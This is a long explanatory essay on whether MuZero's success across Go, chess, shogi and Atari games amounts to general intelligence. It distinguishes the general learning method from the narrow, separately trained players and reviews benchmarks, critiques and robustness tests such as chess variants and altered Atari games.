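# Does MuZero's breadth across games amount to general intelligence?

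## Two things that can be general: the learning method and the trained player

MuZero is a method for teaching a computer to play games, developed by DeepMind, Alphabet's London-based AI company. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported results on Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and 57 Atari 2600 video games. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier superhuman DeepMind program, in the three board games and set a new record for average score on the Atari games, all without being given the rules. Earlier methods that excelled at chess and Go had done poorly at Atari, and vice versa.

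MuZero's range of games invites comparison with general intelligence, which people usually take to mean competence that is not tied to one kind of task. But the name MuZero can refer to either the learning method or a trained player. The learning method consists of the training procedure, the network design and the search, which the researchers applied separately to each game. A trained player is a single network with fixed settings, produced by running that method. A general method can produce narrow players, so the method's breadth does not show how broad any one player is.

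### Learning from one chess move

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward. The program acts, the game moves to a new situation, and sometimes the program receives a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. In an Atari game, the reward is the points scored. In chess, it comes only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The program isn't told which of its moves led to the result, so it has to learn over many games which choices tend to lead to reward.

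Two terms recur throughout the field, and Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, define both. A policy assigns a probability to every available action in a given situation. The value of a situation is the total reward that a player who follows the policy can expect from there on:

value = expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count less. DeepMind set γ to 1 for board games, so the value of a chess position is the expected result of the game.

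In AlphaZero and MuZero, a neural network estimates policy and value together. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a chess position, into an output. The calculation uses a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which hold everything the network has learned. Training from scratch means starting with random weights, so the program plays randomly at first.

Suppose White can take a pawn with the queen in a chess game. AlphaZero's network assigns a probability of 50% to the capture, 20% to a quiet knight move, and 30% to all other moves combined. It estimates the position's value at +0.1, slightly in White's favour. These figures are invented for illustration.

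Before deciding whether to play the capture, the program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one line at a time. Each line starts from the position on the board. At every step, the search favours moves that combine a high probability from the policy, good results in earlier lines and few previous visits. When the line reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network estimates the policy and value there, and the program averages that value into the record of every move along the line. Plaat's *Learning to Play*, a textbook with a preface dated April 2020, contrasts this with the older minimax search of chess programs, which tried all moves. Monte Carlo search samples moves and deliberately leaves some out.

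In one of the simulated lines, Black can trap the queen after the capture. This lowers the average for the capture, so the program explores the knight move more in later simulations. DeepMind used 800 simulations per move in the board games. If 60 of them went through the capture, 600 through the knight move and 140 through other moves, the shares of visits would be 7.5%, 75% and 17.5%. These shares form a better policy than the one the network first proposed, and the program chooses its move from them.

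Training turns this one-off correction into a lasting one. Assume that White goes on to win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the first paper on AlphaZero, give the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's value v with the actual result z. In the example it is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, so the estimate was too low and training raises it. The second term compares the network's policy p with the search policy π, and it falls as p shifts from the capture to the knight move. The third term penalizes large weights θ, and c sets the strength of the penalty. After each batch of positions, the training program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. In a similar position, the network is then likely to give the capture a lower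 probability before any search begins, so the search can use its simulations on subtler choices.

In this example the same network also chose Black's moves. Learning from games against itself, which is called self-play, means the system needs no human partner and always faces an opponent of about its own strength.

Most Atari games offer nothing comparable. In Ms. Pac-Man, the console moves the ghosts the same way however good the player has become. Even in Pong, which looks like a contest between two sides, the console controls the other paddle. MuZero still learns from its own play in these games, in that it plays with its current weights, stores what happened and trains on the record, but it does not play against itself. Schrittwieser and colleagues use "selfplay" more loosely, applying it also to the computers that generated Atari experience.

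### From AlphaGo to MuZero

MuZero is the last in a line of DeepMind programs, each of which used less human input than the one before. AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had learned from millions of moves in human games. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and learned Go by self-play from random weights, but it still exploited the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or mirrored. AlphaZero gave up that assumption, which is false for chess, and used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's search still used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognize the end of a game. Inside the search, MuZero replaces all of this with a learned model, the part of the network that predicts the consequences of moves. It receives a list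 of legal moves only for the position actually on the board. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind's announcement of the published version, sums up the sequence as the removal of human data, then domain knowledge, then known rules.

So the method became more general at each step, in the sense that engineers had to supply less that was specific to one game. Silver and colleagues still tailored parts of AlphaZero to each game. They scaled the random noise that makes it explore to the typical number of legal moves, and they designed a separate encoding of the board and moves.

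### How researchers score Atari play

Raw Atari scores say little when set side by side, because one game pays out points in ones and another in thousands. Researchers therefore use the human-normalized score:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

Random play scores 0% and the human tester scores 100%. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play earned 1.72 points on average, the human tester 30.47 and MuZero 864. On this scale, MuZero's score is (864 − 1.72) ÷ (30.47 − 1.72) = 862.28 ÷ 28.75 = 29.99, or about 2,999%.

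Such a figure depends on how a game awards points as well as on skill. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and MuZero won 21 to 0. Its normalized score there is only 118%, because the human tester won by 14.59 points on average and the largest possible margin is 21. A score of 100% represents a human tester rather than an expert. According to *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the human testers in the 2015 study that set the pattern for these comparisons had about two hours to learn each game.

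Atari 100k is also based on that two-hour figure. Kaiser and colleagues introduced the test because the best methods of the time needed the equivalent of weeks of play to learn a single game. An agent may make 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames per game, or 1.85 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second. MuZero's main Atari runs used 20 billion frames per game, which is 50,000 times as much and equals more than ten years of uninterrupted play.

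Later methods have closed much of this gap. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, an agent based on MuZero. Within the two-hour budget, it reached a mean human-normalized score of 190% and a median of 116%. It was the first agent to exceed the human testers on both measures, though it beat them in only 14 of the 26 games; a few very high scores can raise a mean considerably. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, held the best result on the test when *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) appeared.

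EfficientZero, like MuZero, begins each game with random weights, so these results don't prove that such agents now learn as people do. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people learn Atari games so fast partly because they already know that planes fly, balls roll and bullets destroy aliens. In its usual form, Atari 100k therefore measures how quickly a learning method produces a competent player of one game, not what that player could do in another.

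### Two readings of "MuZero plays sixty games"

MuZero plays sixty games only in the sense that researchers used one method to train sixty separate players, one for each game. Silver and colleagues describe the same practice for AlphaZero: "We trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game." For MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues list the hardware used per game. Each board game took 16 specialized chips for training and 1,000 for generating play, and each Atari game took 8 for training and 32 for generating play.

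A network for Go takes a 19 by 19 grid as input and a network for chess takes an 8 by 8 grid, and the two games have different sets of moves, so nobody could use the Go player for chess without rebuilding parts of it. The Atari players do share a format, since they all receive screen images of the same size and choose among the same 18 joystick actions. One could connect the Breakout player to Pong without rebuilding it, but its weights would still come entirely from training on Breakout.

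Public accounts often blur the distinction between the learning method and the trained player. DeepMind's web page *AlphaZero and MuZero* describes the two as "powerful, general AI systems". It also accurately credits "a single algorithm" with learning in a range of settings, and calls both programs steps towards "general and capable AI systems", which implies that such systems are still to come. The page therefore uses "general" for both the method and what it produces. Engadget's *DeepMind's latest AI can master games without being told their rules* described a likely breakthrough in general-purpose AI. The data scientist Jon Krohn went further in *muzero learning without rules*, writing that MuZero can "simultaneously master" video games and board games, which he counted as a significant advance towards artificial general intelligence. But MuZero's results came from sixty separate training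 runs, so no single trained player mastered both kinds of game.

The mistake is most explicit in claims about transfer, which means better or faster performance on one task because of earlier training on another. AlphaZero's engineers used the same program design for Go and chess, but its chess network started from random weights and so contained no knowledge of Go. A popular account in Vietnamese on the news site Znews nevertheless says that AlphaZero carried abilities it learned in Go over to chess. It also credits MuZero's mastery of board games and simple video games to "transfer learning", and adds that applying knowledge from one field to a related one is the key to human intelligence. If the systems had transferred knowledge in this way, that would be a serious argument for calling MuZero generally intelligent.

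Well-informed readers also confuse the learning method with the trained player. In an online discussion of a later DeepMind agent, someone asked whether a single agent could learn both chess and Go, and a commenter replied that MuZero had already done this. Another participant asked whether MuZero had in fact used a separate agent for each game. The commenter had always assumed that MuZero was one system for every game, but withdrew the claim after going back to the published paper.

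The breadth of the method still matters. Few procedures can produce a strong player in Go, chess and Breakout, and some people would locate intelligence in that capacity to learn, regardless of what the individual players can do. Others would look for it in what a player can do when it meets something new. Whether MuZero has general intelligence is therefore two questions, which a sixty-first game can illustrate. The first is whether the learning method, starting again from random weights, would produce a strong player of that game too, how much practice and human adjustment this would take, and whether such an ability should count as general intelligence. The second is whether an already trained network would play the new game any better because of what it had learned before. The ability of one trained player to handle tasks outside its training is called task-agnostic competence.

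## MuZero: one method trained separately on sixty games

A MuZero network consists of three functions, which Schrittwieser and colleagues define as follows:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the observations o, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a hidden state s⁰, a block of numbers. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move a and calculates the next hidden state and the move's reward r. The prediction function f calculates a policy p and a value v from any hidden state. The superscript k counts the imagined moves since the real position. AlphaZero had a counterpart only of f and used the game's written rules where MuZero uses h and g.

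### One position through the search

In the earlier chess position, White can capture a pawn with the queen or make a quiet knight move. The function h encodes the board once, and the search then works only with hidden states. For every move from every hidden state in its tree, the program stores the move's visit count N, the average value Q of the lines through it, the probability P the network gives it, the predicted reward and the next hidden state.

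A simulation begins with selection. Starting from the real position, the program repeatedly picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N)

Total visits means the visits to all moves from the same hidden state. The factor c starts at 1.25 and has risen only to about 1.29 after 800 simulations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 simulations have gone by. The capture has a probability of 0.5, 20 visits and an average value of 0.45, on a scale where 0 is a loss for White and 1 a win. The knight move has a probability of 0.2, 6 visits and an average value of 0.60. Their scores are:

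capture: 0.45 + 1.25 × 0.5 × 5.48 ÷ 21 = 0.61

knight move: 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 5.48 ÷ 7 = 0.80

If no other move scores higher, the program follows the knight move. It then chooses Black's reply in the same way, but favouring what is good for Black, and continues until it picks a move that is not yet in the tree.

Expansion adds that move to the tree. The program runs g once to get the new hidden state and the reward, and f once to get that state's policy and value. Suppose the value is 0.74 for White. During backup, the program uses this value to update every move along the line. The knight move now has 7 visits, and its average value is (6 × 0.60 + 0.74) ÷ 7 = 0.62. In Atari games, the program also adds the rewards that g predicted along the way, discounting later ones.

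The search enforces the rules of chess only at the real position. Past that point, the program can feed g an illegal rook move, or a move after checkmate, and g will still produce a hidden state. This does little harm in practice. Illegal moves never occur in the recorded games, so f soon learns to give them very low probabilities. The network also learns to keep predicting the same result once a game is over.

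### What training compares

To train the network, the program picks a moment t from a stored game and applies h to the observations up to that point. It then runs g five times, using the five moves that the player actually made next, and compares the predictions with the record:

loss = Σ [policy loss(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + value loss(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ)] + Σ reward loss(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + c‖θ‖²

The first sum runs over k = 0 to 5 and the second over k = 1 to 5. The policy target π, the penalty on large weights and, in board games, the value target z are the same as in AlphaZero. In Atari, z is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's value estimate at the tenth step, all discounted. The reward target u is the reward the game gave. Training adjusts h, g and f together to lower the total.

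Every target in this formula comes from the game in progress. Two Breakout networks could have identical policy, value and reward losses even if one represents the ball's movement in a form that would also be useful in Pong and the other in a form that depends on Breakout's wall of bricks. The penalty on large weights is lower for the network with smaller weights, which need not be the one whose representation would be useful in Pong.

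MuZero's hidden state also doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen or the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues deliberately left out this requirement so that the network could ignore anything irrelevant to reward, value and policy. In their words, the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". Knowledge that would be useful in another game can therefore arise only as a by-product, and the next training run starts without any such knowledge.

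### The results of 2019 and 2020

Each MuZero player trained on one million batches of stored positions. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go it slightly exceeded AlphaZero, although its network did less calculation for each position in the search.

The learned model of Go also worked well in longer searches than those used in training. Training searches took about a tenth of a second, but when Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed up to ten seconds, MuZero still matched an AlphaZero player that searched with the true rules. Longer searches helped much less in Atari, where scores levelled off at around 100 simulations and choosing moves from the policy alone already worked well.

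The Atari results fall into two groups, according to how much play the agents had in each game. All scores are human-normalized:

| Agent | Frames per game | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| R2D2, the previous record holder | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |
| LASER, the previous best with little data | 200 million | 431% | not given |

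MuZero Reanalyze is a variant that learns more from each recorded game. It repeats the search on old positions with the latest weights, trains on the improved results, and uses each position about twenty times as often as standard MuZero does. Trained on a hundredth of the frames, it reached a median score a little over a third of standard MuZero's.

R2D2 does not search, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the 57 games. To test whether search was responsible, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero's network on Ms. Pac-Man without search, using R2D2's learning rule. Its final score matched R2D2's and was far below MuZero's. They suggest that search gives the network better targets to learn from.

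MuZero outscored the human tester in 51 games, but beating the tester did not always take impressive play. In Tennis it averaged 0, with no variation over 1,000 games. That counts as 153% because the human tester lost by about 8 points on average. An earlier agent, Ape-X, won by 24.

Training MuZero again on the same game can also produce a very different player. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it ten times on each of five games. In Q*bert, the ten players averaged 237,394 points with a standard deviation of 193,266, while the player in their main results scored 72,276.

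### Six games below the human score

In all six games where MuZero scored poorly, points are rare or arrive long after the actions that earned them.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | MuZero | Human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 3.4% |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 | 0.0% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 | 22.0% |
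| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −100.9% |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 | −10.6% |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to make a long loop around the first room and jump over a monster to reach the key that earns the first points. A beginner pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far. Every reward in the stored games is then zero, and the network correctly learns to predict rewards and values of zero. With Q the same for every move, the selection formula distributes visits roughly according to P. The search therefore returns nearly the same policy it started with, and training on it changes very little.

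The only way out is to stumble on the key. MuZero explores by adding some randomness to its choice of moves, and it has no incentive to visit places it has not seen. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) point out in *What model does MuZero learn?* that shallow exploration of this general kind often fails when rewards are sparse. One remedy is to reward an agent for reaching poorly understood situations.

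Delayed rewards cause a different problem. MuZero's Atari players discount by 0.997 per decision, so a reward 1,000 decisions away counts for only about 5% of its value (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At four frames per decision, 1,000 decisions take little more than a minute of play. The value target includes only ten real rewards, which cover two-thirds of a second, and the network estimates everything later. In Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates comes at the end of the run, MuZero did worse than random play, and R2D2 did equally badly.

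Sparse reward is only part of the explanation. Two other agents of the time, R2D2 and Ape-X, beat the human tester in Venture and scored over 2,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge. They did so without look-ahead, so part of the fault must lie in how MuZero explores. This is a weakness of the learning method, so it can affect every new training run on such a game.

### What stayed the same and what people set

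The three functions, the selection formula and the five-step training scheme were the same in all sixty games. The search also rescales values by the highest and lowest it has met in the current tree, so nobody has to tell the program what a good score is in each game. Other settings differed between board games and Atari:

| Setting | Go, chess and shogi | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Input | last 8 positions in Go and shogi, last 100 in chess | last 32 colour images and the 32 actions that led to them |
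| Encoding of a move | 1 grid in Go, 8 in chess, 11 in shogi | one of 18 joystick actions |
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Discount | 1 (none) | 0.997 |
| Value target | final result | ten rewards plus an estimate |
| Value loss | squared error | cross-entropy over 601 score levels |
| Reward loss | none | cross-entropy over 601 score levels |
| Stored play | last 1 million games, sampled evenly | last 125,000 stretches of 200 moves, with large value errors sampled more often |

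Cross-entropy measures how much probability the network gave to the right answer. It proved more stable than squared error in Atari, where rewards differ greatly in size.

Some of these choices depend on knowing more about the game than the size of its board. In chess, a player can claim a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, a span of 100 positions. Schrittwieser and colleagues extended the chess input to 100 positions so that the network could predict these draws correctly.

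The human work needed to add a sixty-first game therefore depends on the game. Another Atari game could use the existing settings unchanged, but for a new board game, a person would have to design the input and the encoding of moves before training.

### Marcus's argument about built-in structure

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised the issue of human input before MuZero existed. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) disputes DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero learned "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Marcus describes cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. In a true blank slate, the built-in algorithms would be minimal, and there would be no built-in representations or knowledge.

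By that standard, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started with a great deal built in. Their programmers supplied the tree search, the rules and the structure of the board, and used convolution, a network design that detects the same pattern wherever it appears on the board. DeepMind's earlier Atari program had no rules or tree search, so Marcus considered it closer to a blank slate. He suspected it would have failed at Go, and concluded that AlphaGo's strength came partly from its additional structure.

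Marcus also argued that this structure was the wrong kind. People are not born with the rules of Go or a 19 by 19 grid, but they can learn many games. A human Go player can also switch to a board of another size, try to lose on purpose, or say whether a position is symmetrical. Marcus thought AlphaZero would have to start from scratch for changes like these, and he saw no evidence that it could carry knowledge from one game to another. He predicted that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems.

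MuZero appeared nearly two years later and addresses part of this. Its search doesn't need to be given a game's rules, and the same method mastered Go and most Atari games. Marcus's prediction was right in one sense, since MuZero combines tree search and convolution with a learned model that neither earlier system had. But that model has no knowledge of chess or Go when training begins, so the method became less specific to any one game even though it gained a component.

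A second reply is that built-in structure does not in itself count against generality. Marcus himself cites a theorem showing that every learner needs initial assumptions, and he mainly objects that researchers choose theirs without much thought. The disagreement is over how much built-in structure is needed. At a 2017 debate, Marcus proposed ten candidates for innate machinery, including objects, causality and cost-benefit analysis. The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun replied that none of them had to be built in.

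Marcus's comparison with human players still applies to MuZero, which has a fixed board size, uses a hand-made encoding of moves, and starts training on each game with random weights. His argument is therefore stronger against the trained agents than against the learning method.

### What the method left out

MuZero's dynamics function gives only one next state for each move. That suits chess, but in backgammon the same move can lead to many positions, depending on the dice. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random events for later work, and noted that their method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

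Several successors extended MuZero's range. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes Stochastic MuZero, which handles chance in backgammon and the number puzzle 2048. Sampled MuZero handles very large or continuous sets of actions, such as the forces a robot can apply. MuZero Unplugged learns from existing records of play. None of these three was designed to handle hidden information. *MiniZero* (2023), which compares AlphaZero and MuZero in several games, also covers Gumbel MuZero, which learns more efficiently. According to He and colleagues, Gumbel MuZero plays Go strongly even with two or four simulations per move.

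These extensions support the claim that the learning method is general, because the same basic design now works for dice games, continuous control and learning from stored data. But researchers had to identify each limitation and redesign the method to overcome it.

### The price of starting again

Each Atari run used 40 specialized chips for 12 hours, or 480 chip-hours per game. Training on all 57 games would take a single chip more than three years.

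Each of MuZero's Atari players trained on about a decade of play, which adds up to about 600 years across all 57 games. MuZero Reanalyze used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* reports that AlphaZero trained on 21 million games, and estimates that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many.

MuZero is trained separately on each game, so mastering 57 games does not reduce the training it needs for the next one. We would normally expect a player with that much experience to find the next game easier. The researcher François Chollet argues that skill acquired with unlimited data is poor evidence of intelligence, and on his view the amount of training MuZero needs for each game counts against it.

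### Less data, but still a fresh start

EfficientZero reduced the practice to two hours per game by making three changes to MuZero. The most important change was to how the dynamics function, g, is trained. In MuZero, g learns only from rewards, values and policies. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* argues that these provide too little information when the system has played only briefly, especially if rewards are sparse. EfficientZero therefore also trains g to predict the hidden state that h produces from the next real screen. That state contains hundreds of numbers, so the model has much more to learn from at each step than a single reward.

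The second change is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps, so it does not need to predict exactly when a reward will arrive. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball but hard to say in which frame the point will be lost. The third change deals with old recordings, which show how an earlier, weaker player continued from a position. EfficientZero therefore uses the recorded rewards for the first steps and an estimate from its current model for the rest.

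With these changes, EfficientZero came close to the level of DQN, DeepMind's early Atari program, using 500 times less data. But the new training target, like the others, comes from the game being learned. EfficientZero therefore learns each game faster, but its training does no more to favor knowledge that would be useful elsewhere.

Newer methods follow the same pattern. BBF learns without look-ahead, trains repeatedly on the same recordings, and resets part of its network during training. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists BBF's Atari 100k results as a mean of 225% and a median of 92%. BBF beat the human testers in 12 of the 26 games. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists a mean of 125% for DreamerV3, a widely used method that trains inside its own learned model, and 93% for the paper's new method.

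The averages hide large gaps. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) combines BBF with an ensemble, a group of networks whose estimates the program pools. The combination scored 1,205 points in Alien, more than BBF alone but only about 15% on the human-normalized scale. MuZero, with its far larger budget, had reached 10,748% in the same game. In Amidar, the combination reached about 16%.

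Atari 100k also leaves out most of MuZero's failures. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores for the benchmark's 26 games, which include only one of the six games in which MuZero fell below the human score, Private Eye. A rising average on this test is therefore almost no evidence about performance on Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall.

Separate training remains normal with larger training budgets too. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports training its agent, Wayfarer, five times on each game, with 200 million frames per run. Multi-game versions of MuZero exist, but *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) still uses agents trained on one game each as the standard to beat.

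### What the learned model contains

If a trained MuZero player had worked out the rules of its game, it might be able to apply them more widely, at least within that game. Two groups of researchers have examined the learned model to see how far it captures the rules.

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero players on Cart Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart; 30 on Lunar Lander, where the task is to land a spacecraft; and 20 on Breakout. They gave the learned model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the actual total. The model was very accurate over one or two steps. Its errors grew with the length of the sequence and were larger for sequences that the player was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made inaccurate predictions about the better play that the same player developed later.

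The next experiment removed the policy's influence on the search by giving every move the same starting probability. It also replaced the value estimates with random continuations inside the model. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but far less well than it did with the true environment.

This was a harsher test than normal play, in which MuZero uses both its policy and its value estimates. With both, the players did substantially better when they searched than when they followed the policy alone. According to He and colleagues, search helped because the policy kept it on familiar moves, where the model is accurate. They speculate that the model mainly helps the network estimate values and policies, and does less to discover better plans.

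In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's hidden states. They trained five fairly small MuZero networks, one each for 9 by 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. They added a decoder to each, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from a hidden state. In the board games the decoder drew the stones accurately, and the picture remained good for several imagined moves. The Atari pictures were worse, with the ball missing in Breakout and the ghosts blurred in Ms. Pac-Man.

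One Gomoku search tree included impossible moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after Black had already won. The boards decoded from the model became blurred after these moves, but its value estimates still favoured Black. Over 500 games, such estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end.

Guei and colleagues also explain why an imperfect model can support strong play. The search averages many value estimates, and in Go the errors partly cancelled out. But in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell when the search grew to thousands of simulations.

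The clear pictures of Go boards probably overstate somewhat how much visual detail MuZero normally keeps, because training with a decoder pushes the network to keep detail that the standard loss does not require. Even so, the decoder did worse on positions from the beginning of training, which the finished players no longer reached. It drew stones that were not there and left out bricks, ghosts and balls. Those positions were legal and the rules had not changed, but what the players had learned was most reliable in the kinds of position that their own play produced.

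## Small changes to a familiar game: chess variants, altered Atari games and unusual Go positions

If castling were removed from chess, most of what a strong player knows would still be true. Small changes like this show how well a player's skill carries over beyond the exact game it learned. Researchers have made such changes in chess and Atari games, while in Go they kept the rules and led strong programs into unusual positions.

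### Nine changes to the rules of chess

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) looked for rule changes that would make chess livelier for professionals, who draw many games and prepare their openings at home with computers. The team included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They kept the board, pieces and starting position, and made one main change in each of nine variants. AlphaZero then played thousands of games against itself under each set of rules. White's score in the table counts a draw as half a win, so 50% means that moving first brings no advantage.

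| Rule set | Change | White's score at 1 second per move | White's score at 1 minute per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | none | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No castling | neither side may castle | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| No castling (10) | no castling in the first ten moves | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Pawn one square | pawns never move two squares | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Stalemate = win | forcing stalemate wins the game | 53.0% | 51.1% |
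| Torpedo | pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Semi-torpedo | pawns may also move two squares from the third rank | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| Pawn-back | pawns may step back one square | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Pawn-sideways | pawns may step sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| Self-capture | players may capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% |

Each variant got its own AlphaZero network, trained from scratch with the same settings, even the variant that only delays castling until move eleven. A training run took one million steps of 4,096 positions each, and self-play used 800 simulations per move. Training sampled each self-play position 0.12 times on average, which implies that self-play generated about 34 billion positions per run.

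The learning method worked well on the chess variants without being redesigned, although Tomašev and colleagues suspected that further tuning could have improved some of the networks. In the variants that add new moves, the networks used those moves in a large share of their games. The networks also valued the pieces differently from one variant to another.

The same experiment shows that each player is narrow, or at least that DeepMind expected it to be. The team wanted near-optimal play under each rule set, so it trained a new network for each one and did not measure how much of the classical network's skill would have carried over. One of the team's examples suggests what might have happened. In pawn-one-square chess, Black moved a knight to a5, which looks like a mistake to a classical player because White could push a pawn to b4 and attack two knights at once. Under the new rule the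 pawn needs two moves to get there, so Black has time to respond. A classical AlphaZero network would probably rate the knight move poorly too, but its search could correct this if someone gave it the new rules. MuZero's search would have more trouble, because a model learned from classical chess would still let White's pawn reach b4 in one move.

Human masters took up no-castling chess without any comparable retraining. Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first grandmaster match under this rule in London in December 2019. A tournament in Chennai followed in January 2020, and 89% of its games had a winner. These events do not measure how much strength the players lost, since their opponents were just as new to the game. The study itself contains better evidence, because the nine variants had no established players to test the networks against, and Tomašev and colleagues relied partly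 on Kramnik to assess the quality of play. His understanding of chess carried over well enough for him to judge networks trained only on the new rules.

A single network can learn to play under several sets of rules. KataGo, an open-source Go program built on AlphaZero's approach, uses one network for many board sizes and several versions of the rules, according to its training website. Its training includes this variety, so its flexibility is not evidence of how well it would play under a rule that its training left out.

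### Easier versions of Atari games

To test how a trained player responds to changes in its game, researchers have to alter the game after training and keep the player's weights fixed. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, did this with HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs.

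Earlier tests of this kind mostly made games harder, so a lower score could simply reflect the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues therefore focused on changes that should leave people's scores the same or raise them. In one variation of Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. In Space Invaders, they moved the shields by one to three pixels, which players often fail to notice.

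The Pong variation targets a shortcut. The console normally moves the opposing paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier research found that trained agents relied on the opponent's paddle to return the ball. Images showing which parts of the screen influenced an agent did not reveal this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. In the altered game, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, which would barely affect a player who watches the ball.

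Blüml and colleagues tested agents including DQN, two of its descendants (C51 and i-DQN), and PPO and IMPALA, which learn a policy directly. They also tested agents that work with a list of the objects on the screen and their properties. Each agent had trained on the original game for 200 million frames. The researchers compared the agents' scores on 17 original games and about 30 variations, after subtracting what random play earns in each version.

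All the agents did worse on the variations overall. SCoBots, which apply decision trees to a list of objects, had the smallest overall drop, at 20%. IMPALA's average stayed above that of an expert human, although the expert scores came from the original games. Colour changes hardly affected the agents that received lists of objects, but most gameplay changes still hurt them badly.

For the human comparison, about 130 people who were not professional gamers each spent 10 to 15 minutes learning one of 15 games. They then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, and much higher in most of those. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also increases the reward for a robbery. They fell more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different, but every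 deep-learning agent's score fell further in that game. IMPALA, the most robust of those agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

Some features of this comparison favour the people. They played the variation last, after the most practice, and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. Blüml and colleagues also picked the 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and they expected people to do well. The results show that an agent can play a game very well and then fail at a version that beginners find easier, but we can't use them to estimate how often a small change to an Atari game would make an agent fail.

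It is less clear why the agents failed. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. The evidence is good in Pong, where the researchers identified the cue the agent relied on and removed it. In a game such as Freeway, the agent may instead have failed because the altered screens were unlike any in its training. Both explanations count against broad competence, but only shortcut learning implies that the agent had learned the original game wrongly.

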